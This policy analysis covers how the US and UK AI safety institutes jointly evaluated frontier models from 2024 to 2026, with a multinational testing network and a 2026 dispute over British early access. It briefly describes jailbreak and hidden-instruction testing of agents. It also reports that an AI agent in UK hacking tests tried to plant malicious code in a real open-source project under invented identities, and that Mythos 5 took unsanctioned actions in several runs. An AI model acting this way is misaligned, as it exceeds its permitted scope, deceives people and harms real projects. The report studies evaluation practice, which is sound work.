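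Each evaluation consisted of two parallel tests, published together. The institutes wrote in each report that they "each ran independent tests" and worked together on methods and interpreting the findings. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the tests "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks.

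The institutes still cooperated on methods. They used the same basic agent, drew on the same list of tools, and followed the same procedure for trying out their tests on practice tasks before the full run. CAISI had also adapted Cybench and MLAgentBench to run on AISI's Inspect software. This is roughly what the 2024 memorandum meant by a shared approach to evaluations. But each set of results belongs to one institute. The only questions both seem to have used were in the Sonnet safeguard tests and came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, but the institutes used different attacks and graded the answers differently.

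Running separate tests was reasonable for two institutes with little time. They tested more than they could have with a single shared test, and an error in one institute's software could not affect the other's results. However, hardly any result could be checked against a second measurement.

### What each institute could have checked

Each institute had its own access to the model, so either could have run a few of the other's public questions to check whether both had the same version. It is less clear whether the public later got that version. The report on Sonnet gives the tested model the same name as the released one, but warns that it was a pre-release version and that an updated one might score differently. For o1, the institutes knew that the public version would have more protections.

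AISI could check its partner's work more easily than CAISI could. All of CAISI's capability tests came from public sets and ran on AISI's own software, so AISI could have repeated them while its access lasted. CAISI could have repeated the 15 public challenges in AISI's cyber test, but it would have needed AISI to share the other 32. Neither report mentions an exchange of private tasks or logs in its account of the shared methods, though the institutes may have exchanged them.

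Both institutes put their names on the cover of the reports, but three small errors suggest that they did not check each other's figures closely. In the Sonnet report, the best comparison score on MLAgentBench is 48% in the summary and 46.2% in the table of results. In the o1 report, o1's score on AISI's apprentice-level tasks is 46% in the summary and 36% in the results. NIST's web page uses 36%, but there were 13 such tasks, and solving four or five of them gives 31% or 38%. The o1 report also describes nine MLAgentBench tasks, but its table lists eight, and the average matches those eight. None of these errors changes a conclusion, though a careful reader can find all three in an hour.

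Comparing scores would have been a poor check in any case. For both reports, CAISI ran MLAgentBench on the same public version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the eight tasks that appear in both tables, the model's average score fell from 44% in November to 30% in December. CAISI allowed more attempts and more messages in December, but limited each attempt to two hours of running time, while attempts in November could last up to ten. The time limit or chance may explain the drop. If one institute's score for an unchanged model can move 14 points in a month, a partner that reran a test and got a different score would need the settings and logs to tell whether it had found a mistake.

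Outsiders know only that AISI's biology results exist. CAISI may well have seen them. If it has not, the partners worked separately on the subject where a second opinion matters most.

### The safeguard work of 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described longer and deeper cooperation with both institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for the user, and later searched the released version for security weaknesses. It found two, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of the report. In May, AISI began testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI made a series of repairs. AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the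 end.

AISI had much deeper access than any described in the 2024 reports. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, "helpful-only" models, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users for misuse. OpenAI also switched off some protections on request and met AISI staff about once a week. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise describes both institutes testing its systems at various stages of development.

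OpenAI argues that ongoing work of this kind yields more than a single test before release. That is probably right for the company and its users, since testers who return after each fix can see whether it worked. Such work is less useful to an ally as a check on its partner. In OpenAI's case, the institutes worked on different problems, so they could not compare results. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) nonetheless describes CAISI's research and evaluations as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute".

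The public evidence for the 2025 work also comes mainly from the companies, which had an incentive to present it favorably. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received in-depth access and non-public details of the safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. OpenAI's post has no table of scores like those from 2024.

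### The agreements of 2026

CAISI's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI widened its access. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's new instructions. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the American government may take part. In 2024 NIST had named AISI as a partner in its feedback to the companies, but the 2026 announcement does not mention Britain or any other ally. It lists an understanding of "international AI competition" among the aims.

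Microsoft signed with both institutes and announced the two agreements together, but they cover different work. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company and CAISI will develop methods, datasets and procedures for probing how systems fail or can be misused. Microsoft and AISI will study how to evaluate high-risk abilities and safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the British agreement in much the same terms and does not mention CAISI. Neither announcement provides for the institutes to test a Microsoft model together or share their results with each other.

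AISI had also begun a research partnership with Google DeepMind in late 2025, which includes shared access to data, according to UK AISI's 2025 review. By mid-2026, both institutes therefore worked with at least four of the same developers, up from two at the time of the joint reports. That gave them more chances to test together, but a developer could still deny access to one institute while working with the other. Anthropic later did this when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testers before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

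Most of the institutes' work never becomes public. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. AISI tested over 30 models in its first two years and, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, shared the results mainly within government and with the companies. The two joint reports are a small part of that total, and the institutes could have privately compared results on many other models.

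### Whether the governments kept the 2024 promise

At least one joint American and British evaluation followed in 2026. UK AISI lists a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities among its entries for July and describes it as a joint evaluation with CAISI. Kimi is a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has let anyone download earlier versions. "Joint" could mean two parallel tests, as it did when the institutes used the word in 2024. There appears to be no public joint report from 2026 on an American company's unreleased model.

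Choosing a Chinese model makes sense for both sides because it fits CAISI's task of assessing adversaries' models and didn't require any American company to give a foreign government access. The test also resembles the joint exercise on a publicly accessible model that the two governments announced in April 2024 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

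Sonnet and o1 do not strictly count towards the promise, because neither was public when the institutes tested it. Most people would overlook this, since an unreleased model is harder to get and more useful to test. Both institutes also ran their tests on two public models, GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if parallel tests count as joint, the governments had kept their promise by November 2024. If the public model must be the subject of the exercise, the tests that could count are the later one of Kimi K3, assuming it was already public when they tested it, and the wider Network's exercises, which began in the same month as the Sonnet report. The promise had no deadline, so even on that reading neither government broke it.

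## Three joint testing exercises by the Network's institutes

The joint tests of Sonnet and o1 needed the consent of two companies. The Network's three joint exercises mostly did not need company consent, because all but one of the models they tested had open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. The members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and treated the scores as secondary. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about any particular model, but better evidence of how far the results of two honest institutes can differ. A partner has to know this before it can check another institute's results.

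| | November 2024 (pilot) | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading institutes | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages); United Kingdom (cyber) | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom (cyber) |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each strand, unnamed |
| Tasks | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Up to 699 requests per language; cyber challenges | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 cyber challenges |
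| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 (leaks and fraud) |
| Institutes known to have run models | The three leaders | The three leaders, Australia | The two leaders, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

### The pilot

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a large model from Meta. According to slides by Korea AISI, South Korea's institute, the tests used three public question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages). CAISI ran MMMLU in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. The tests did not cover weapons or hacking, which suited an exercise meant to compare methods.

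The Korean slides list the need for matching methods as one of the pilot's two results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the third exercise, repeats the earlier exercises' lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

### Ten languages in February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short summary for a meeting in Paris. AISI ran the tests on cyber-attacks. France contributed its own tasks to these tests, and Japan and South Korea translated others.

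In the larger strand, the members tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated requests about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, along with a set of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. Singapore's institute put the requests to both models using its own testing software, Moonshot. A third model marked each reply as acceptable or unacceptable. People at the members' institutes then marked the replies in the languages they knew, and their marks were final.

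On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. In most languages the rate was slightly lower than in English, and in all of them it was within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model replied acceptably to jailbreaks only about half the time.

The automatic judge was a poor substitute for human annotators in some languages. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese replies and 15% of the Telugu ones. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 of the Japanese requests. For one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable replies, and the judge flagged 41 of them. For the other, it flagged 11 of 30. The judge never rejected a reply that the annotators had accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. It rated 90% of the first model's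 replies acceptable, while the annotators rated 80% acceptable. Two institutes could therefore report figures ten points apart for identical transcripts if one relied on the judge and the other on annotators.

Human verdicts varied too. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. A French and an English annotator disagreed about two similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Verdicts also depended on which country's law applied. Canada's institute translated requests into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016.

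Japan and Australia came closest to checking a partner's work. Their institutes ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same test settings as Singapore but slightly different computing set-ups. In Japan's run, 63.7% of the Japanese jailbreaks worked on one model, so about 36% failed. In Singapore's run, about 50% failed on the weaker model. A gap that large on 251 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. However, people scored the replies in Singapore's run, while a model apparently scored those in Japan's. The two figures alone cannot show whether the scoring or the computing set-up caused the gap.

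### AI agents in July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, and UK AISI described it as the Network's largest. The full report is *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the strand on leaks and fraud, each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email program. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent but either led the agent to a file or web page with a harmful instruction hidden in it, or left out information the agent needed to act safely.

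Singapore's institute ran the main tests. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the nine languages, and the other passed 23%. The best result in any language was about 57%. These rates were lower than the February rates for chat questions, although the models and tasks also differed.

An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, either by refusing a harmless task or, in one group of tasks, by being unable to use its tools. When tested in English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks. An institute that counted only harmful actions would therefore have reported a much better safety record from the same transcripts.

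This time two models acted as judges. They disagreed with the human annotators on an average of 23% and 28% of tasks, more often than the judge in February had. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The human annotators failed these agents for starting, while some judges passed them because they had not finished.

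The cyber strand was better designed for learning how much settings matter. AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office ran the tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the AI Office was one of the three members involved. All three began with a common baseline, then each changed one setting at a time. They tested two open-weight models, called E and F, on two public sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and the easier Intercode.

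| What changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; Model F's barely moved |
| Instructions to the agent | Scores fell by up to 6 points, but the effect was not statistically significant |
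| Limit on how much text the agent could process | Doubling it brought almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off |
| Removing a tool | Scores fell slightly, and agents processed far more text |

Seah and colleagues suspect that temperature affected Model F less because two other settings already limited how unusual its choices could be. An institute that copied a partner's test and matched the temperature but not those two settings could get a different score without knowing why.

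UK AISI's summary reverses the two models' results, with F declining and E largely unaffected. The summary is probably wrong, since the full report repeats its version in several places. But neither document names the models, so an outsider cannot rerun the test to check.

Faults in the test environment also lowered the scores. The testers searched the records for signs of such faults, such as missing files or services that did not respond, and found them in 40% of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. An institute that corrected the file name without reporting it would have got a higher score than a partner that left it unchanged.

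### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the published accounts of all three exercises to code each member's part in designing the tests and running the models. This gave 29 records, one for each of the ten members in each exercise, except the United States in the third.

The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Singapore and the United Kingdom did both in all three exercises. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise, but Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 it annotated and analysed the Swahili replies, and by July it had also written ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore then ran.

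Adan and colleagues caution that the documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada is rich but ended up in much the same position as Kenya, so money alone does not explain the pattern. A missing record also does not prove that an institute did nothing. The published report on the pilot names only the three leaders, so the other seven members' roles are unknown.

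An institute that only receives transcripts can check less than one that runs the tests. Kenya's staff could see from a transcript whether the judge had misread a Swahili reply, but not whether the reply came from the stated model at the stated settings. They could check that later by running the model themselves if it was open-weight and they had the computers, but they would have to take the leader's word for an unreleased company model. Kenyan staff got credit as co-authors in return for their tasks and language skills, but Adan and colleagues found no documented right to rerun the tests or reuse the materials.

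The United States, by contrast, became less involved. It helped to lead the pilot, gave only input on the cyber analysis in the second exercise, and did not take part in the third. The others still used its work, since the cyber strand in July ran on CAISI's version of Cybench.

Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by October 2026. The two-country test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was not a Network exercise.

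### What the members agreed in 2026

The Network's main joint product of 2026 is written guidance. In February its members published eight points of agreement from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. NIST also announced them, so the United States was still taking part in this part of the Network's work. According to the AI Security Institute, the members agree that testers should set a clear aim before they start, describe each evaluation separately, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They also agree that testers should read transcripts for faults, report the uncertainty of their results, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

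These points are sensible but very general. The best-practice document that followed in July is more useful to a partner because it treats separately two things that "the same test" can mean, obtaining answers in the same way and scoring them in the same way. NAAIMES advises testers always to use the same scoring when they compare models, but the way they obtain answers can vary with their aim. To learn whether one prompt suits a model better than another, they should hold everything else constant. They may need a different prompt for each model if they want to know the most it can do.

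The document also calls for testers to compare an automatic judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, and to work out in advance how many tasks they need. Both steps address weaknesses in the Network's own exercises. Most of the multilingual figures in Vij et al. and Seah et al. come from a single run, and Seah et al. warned that 156 tasks were too few for firm statistical findings.

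However, the guidance does not cover agents, safeguards or how to interpret results. Agents and safeguards were the subjects of the Network's own exercises in 2025, and they matter a great deal to governments worried about cyber-attacks and weapons. The AI Security Institute expects the next round of guidance to concentrate on agents. The members have not settled whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to prioritise when money and time are short, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it. France's institute suggests starting with light tests and going deeper only if the results could change a decision. That would save money, but if two institutes stopped at different depths, they would have few results to compare.

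Nothing in the guidance obliges a member to follow it in its own tests or to show a partner that it has.

### When two institutes' results differ

The guidance doesn't cover interpretation, so a government has to decide for itself how to interpret a partner's result that differs from its own. Suppose two institutes test the same model, each on its own random sample of 100 tasks from the same large pool, with one attempt per task. One finds a success rate of 62% and the other 55%.

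The standard error of the difference measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance if the institutes repeated the exercise with new tasks. For two independent samples it is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points. The observed gap is also 7 points, so it is only one standard error wide. Even if the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The gap is no evidence that either institute made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

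With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the same gap is more than three standard errors wide. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons, so it needs another explanation.

A common rule is to take a gap seriously once it exceeds two standard errors. At the success rates in this example, that threshold is about 11 points if each institute runs 156 separate tasks, the number in the July exercise, and about 22 points if each runs 40, the size of Cybench. Each institute would need roughly 770 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7 points, and few sets of difficult agent tasks are close to that size.

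Using the same tasks can help a lot. If both institutes run the same 100 tasks, neither can have drawn an easier set, and only the tasks on which they disagree affect the gap. Suppose the model solved eight tasks for the first institute but not the second, and one for the second but not the first. The gap is still 7 points, but the standard error is now about 3. The difference is worth investigating, and the institutes know which nine transcripts to read.

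The gain is smaller if the model is erratic. If it solved 27 tasks only for the first institute and 20 only for the second, the gap would again be 7 points, but the standard error would also be nearly 7. Agents do behave like this. In July 2025, each model had mixed results on about half of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Institutes can address this by running each task several times and comparing the averages.

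More tasks and more attempts reduce only the part of the gap that comes from chance, not the part that comes from a difference in method. If one institute scores with an automatic judge and the other with people, the ten-point gap in the Japanese results would remain however many tasks they ran, and with more tasks it would look more like proof that somebody had misreported. The same is true if one institute uses a higher temperature, a different rule for counting passes or a misnamed file. If each institute chooses its own tasks, that choice alone can move a result by 57 points, as Model E's scores on Intercode and Cybench show.

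So two institutes have to agree on the settings before either can use its own result to check the other's. The settings are the exact model version and who serves it, the tasks, the instructions, the tools, temperature and related settings, the limits on text and time, the number of attempts, and the method of scoring. An unexplained gap between the two results is a reason to ask whether a partner reported truthfully only when all of these match. A later section discusses that question.

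Identical settings would make both institutes miss the same things, so they have good reason not to run every test in the same way, but they can still share a common core of tests. If the agreed prompt suits the model badly, for example, both will find the model weak, and their agreement will look reassuring. In the cyber strand of July 2025, the institutes ran a shared baseline first and then each took its own approach. AISI and CAISI could do the same with an unreleased model, spending perhaps a day on 50 shared tasks and the rest of their time on their own methods. Fifty tasks would not reveal small differences, but they could reveal a wrong model version or a broken tool. The institutes would have to agree on the baseline before the model arrived, because their access might end before they noticed that their results differed.

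## The 2026 American request to withhold new models from British testers

CAISI and AISI can compare results only if both receive the model. In September 2026 Anthropic released a new model without giving AISI its usual early access, and press reports soon linked this to a request from the White House. The US government had spent that summer tightening its control over who could use new American models first.

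### American limits on early access, June to August

The main worry was hacking, because Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In late April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups to discuss the dangers of such models, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

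President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers to hand over those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to a first group of "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The Federation objects that the same director both sets and applies the standard, and that no public criteria define a trusted partner. An ally's testing institute has no obvious place in this process.

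The process is voluntary, and the order promises not to turn it into a "licensing regime", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a news article reposted by the University of Georgia. But ten days after the order was signed, the government imposed an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's archived notice, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes the directive as in effect a ban on foreign users. The Commerce Department feared that users could get around the models' safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions.

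Two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The company's executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework did not exist yet.

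In July CNBC reported that the US government now had to approve which organisations received Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes a US official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

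The framework was ready in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes it as tests of what a model could do in a cyber-attack. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep control of them, and the White House had not said whether it would publish the details.

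Of these measures, only the June directive was legally binding. But a developer that had just lost its newest product to a directive would have had good reason not to treat the next request as optional.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request

AISI's own access looked secure that summer. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Reuters reporter Sandle that the institute had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model under voluntary agreements.

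On 1 September Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards, went on general release, and Mythos 5.1, with fewer, went to vetted users. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) credits the nonprofit METR with outside testing and does not mention AISI. A week after the release, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. British testers had not lost access to dangerous models in general, since AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week as Anthropic's release. OpenAI itself puts Astra in its "critical" category for hacking ability.

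Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. It cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day, an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

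Very little about the request is on the record. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Stan reported that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. No named official in either country appears to have confirmed the request, and neither government has published its text or date, so its legal status is unclear. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it an order, but Politico's sources described a request, which a company may refuse.

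The missing date also matters because, if the office made the request after 1 September, it can't explain why AISI had no access before the release. A second possible cause is AISI's disclosure on 4 August that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during its hacking tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved. According to eWeek, Anthropic then paused some outside cyber tests. The outlet also notes that AISI had been allowed to test the previous model, Mythos 5, although that model was also limited to American organisations.

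The White House request is still more likely to be the main cause. Anthropic's statement about access mentioned the US government, not testing accidents, and Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed to the request. But the incident may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree.

It is less clear how many models AISI missed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats all three models as covered by the request, but neither company had confirmed this. If they were, AISI had already lost its chance to test them before release when the request became public.

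### The reported reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, citing the *Telegraph*, writes that AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied privately. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the request was broader than Politico reported or the later account is imprecise.

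AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports. Even if it received the model on the day of the *Telegraph* story, that was 40 days after the release.

Cooperation on the older model continued. On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations of the August incident side by side. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs. It adds that AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

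There is some evidence that early access resumed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 in November, and one of the headings is "UK AISI Testing". Developers normally publish a system card with the model, so AISI very probably tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. The heading is in the part on alignment, which concerns how a model behaves, so it does not establish that AISI also tested the model's hacking ability. No public source appears to confirm that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or that it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

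### The reasons on each side

The American official gave Politico two reasons, ownership ("they're American companies") and security. A model that can find unknown flaws in software will also find them in American government systems, and whoever has it first can repair those flaws before someone else exploits them. Each additional tester adds people who might learn about a flaw, or leak it, before it is repaired.

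This is a serious argument for a short head start, but it is much weaker for Mythos 5.1 after 1 September. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 lets all users, including the public, search source code for vulnerabilities. An attacker could therefore already use the model for part of the work that worried the White House, while a government institute with a record of careful disclosure could not test the version with fewer safeguards.

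Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, an adversary would do better to steal a model from its developer than to wait for a British tester to leak information about it.

The official also called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". That could be consistent with AISI's tests of Mythos 5 and Astra if American agencies had finished with those models first. But the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure, which takes longer than the few weeks in which agencies can test a model. Nobody can say in advance when the agencies will have fixed every problem they find, so a policy with this aim has no natural end date.

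Britain's case rests partly on its record. UK AISI has tested advanced models in areas critical to national security since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The August incident was embarrassing, but it gave Anthropic information it needed. In its September system card, the company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber tests, presumably including AISI's report on the August incident.

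The other part of the case is that British banks, hospitals and ministries face attackers who use the same models. The heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI against sensitive infrastructure. Securing American systems first does not protect British ones, which run much of the same software. A joint review would have let both governments start repairs at the same time, though it would also have spread knowledge of the flaws more widely.

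### What each ally gives and what withdrawal costs

In his 1986 article *Reciprocity in International Relations*, the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equal value in a fixed order, as when two countries cut tariffs by the same amount on the same day. In diffuse reciprocity, each partner contributes because it accepts a general obligation, and expects the benefits to even out over the years rather than in each exchange. Specific reciprocity can lead to repeated retaliation, because each side answers a bad turn with another. Diffuse reciprocity leaves a generous partner open to exploitation, because nobody can say exactly when the other side has fallen behind.

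AISI and CAISI mostly cooperate without expecting a specific return for each contribution. Britain published its testing software without asking for a model in exchange, and American developers gave AISI early access to models without setting what it had to provide. The joint tests of 2024 were closer to a specific exchange, since each institute contributed its own tests of the same model and both got the combined report.

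| What is supplied | Mainly by | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | American developers, under US government influence | AISI loses the chance to test before release, at once and for good |
| Legal power over developers | United States | Britain has only goodwill and its own market to rely on |
| Test software and methods | Both, with much of the software from Britain | The United States keeps what Britain has published and loses later improvements |
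| Skilled staff | Both | Each institute's knowledge of the other's work slowly goes out of date |
| A second opinion | Britain | The United States loses a check on its own tests and may not notice |

These losses are unequal because AISI can never make up a missed pre-release test, whereas CAISI could go on using Britain's published software for months without trouble. CAISI could also get a second opinion from METR and other American testers, though that opinion would not draw on another government's staff and secrets.

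Britain also has little to withhold in retaliation without hurting itself. AISI could keep its findings from CAISI, but a flaw in a model's safeguards endangers British users as much as American ones, and the developer will repair it only if someone reports it. AISI would also have to give up part of its stated work of informing the British government and its allies about new risks.

Britain also cannot strictly exchange one unreleased model for another, because the closest it has to a leading developer is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American owner. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already written in July that it was unclear on what terms Britain would get access to the most advanced AI.

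The request lasted only weeks, so either Britain had some leverage or the United States had little to gain. Public accounts credit Narayan's lobbying, but they do not report what, if anything, Britain offered. Britain doesn't seem to have agreed to stay silent on regulation, because on the day after the *Telegraph* report Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. American policy was also shifting on its own, and on 9 October Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Or the agencies may have finished their review, in which case the policy had run its course and was not reversed.

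### Whether the request broke a promise

No published agreement between the two governments forbids such a request. The 2024 memorandum commits them to a joint test only of a public model, and Mythos 5.1 was not public. Its duty to share information covers an institute's own knowledge and does not extend to a company's property. The 2025 technology deal has nothing on access to models, and the United States had suspended work on it anyway. A British official could still fairly say that the request went against the spirit of both texts.

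CAISI's renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to judge because they may include terms about allies. But any promise in them would be between the US government and a company, so Britain could not invoke it.

AISI's arrangements with the developers are also voluntary. If one of these arrangements promised early access to every new model, the company broke that promise by withholding a model, regardless of who asked it to.

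The request conflicts most plainly with what the administration had told American companies. In June the president had promised not to create a licensing regime, and in July an official had said that companies alone would decide the scope of a release. A request to keep a model from a particular tester is not a licence, but it differs little in practice when it comes from a government that has recently used export controls against the same developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, the parties best placed to complain, both declined to comment.

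### Whether a better clause would have changed the outcome

The 2024 memorandum could have required a government that asks a developer to withhold a model from the ally to notify the ally within, say, two working days. AISI already knew that it had not received Mythos 5.1, but it may not have known whether Anthropic or the White House had made the decision, and therefore whom to persuade. If lobbying did end the request, earlier notice could have ended it sooner. Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, and could have raised the matter there if British officials had known of it by then. A duty to notify would place almost no burden on the United States, and it would work even though developers participate voluntarily, because only the two governments would have to act.

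A limit on delay would do more, but its value depends on when the count starts. A 30-day limit counted from the release of Mythos 5.1 would have expired on 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal but a month too late for a test before release. To allow such a test, the parties would have to count backwards from the release. The executive order lets the US government have a model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get it. Giving the ally the 20 working days in the European Union's code of practice, or about 28 calendar days, would leave the US a head start of only two days. A 20-day head start would leave AISI ten days, still more than the week or less it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

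The governments might therefore agree that neither will ask a developer to withhold a model from the other once release is ten working days away. For Mythos 5.1, this would have ended the American request by mid-August. It would not have given AISI a right to the model, so Anthropic could still have refused access. AISI had disclosed its testing incident only two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests.

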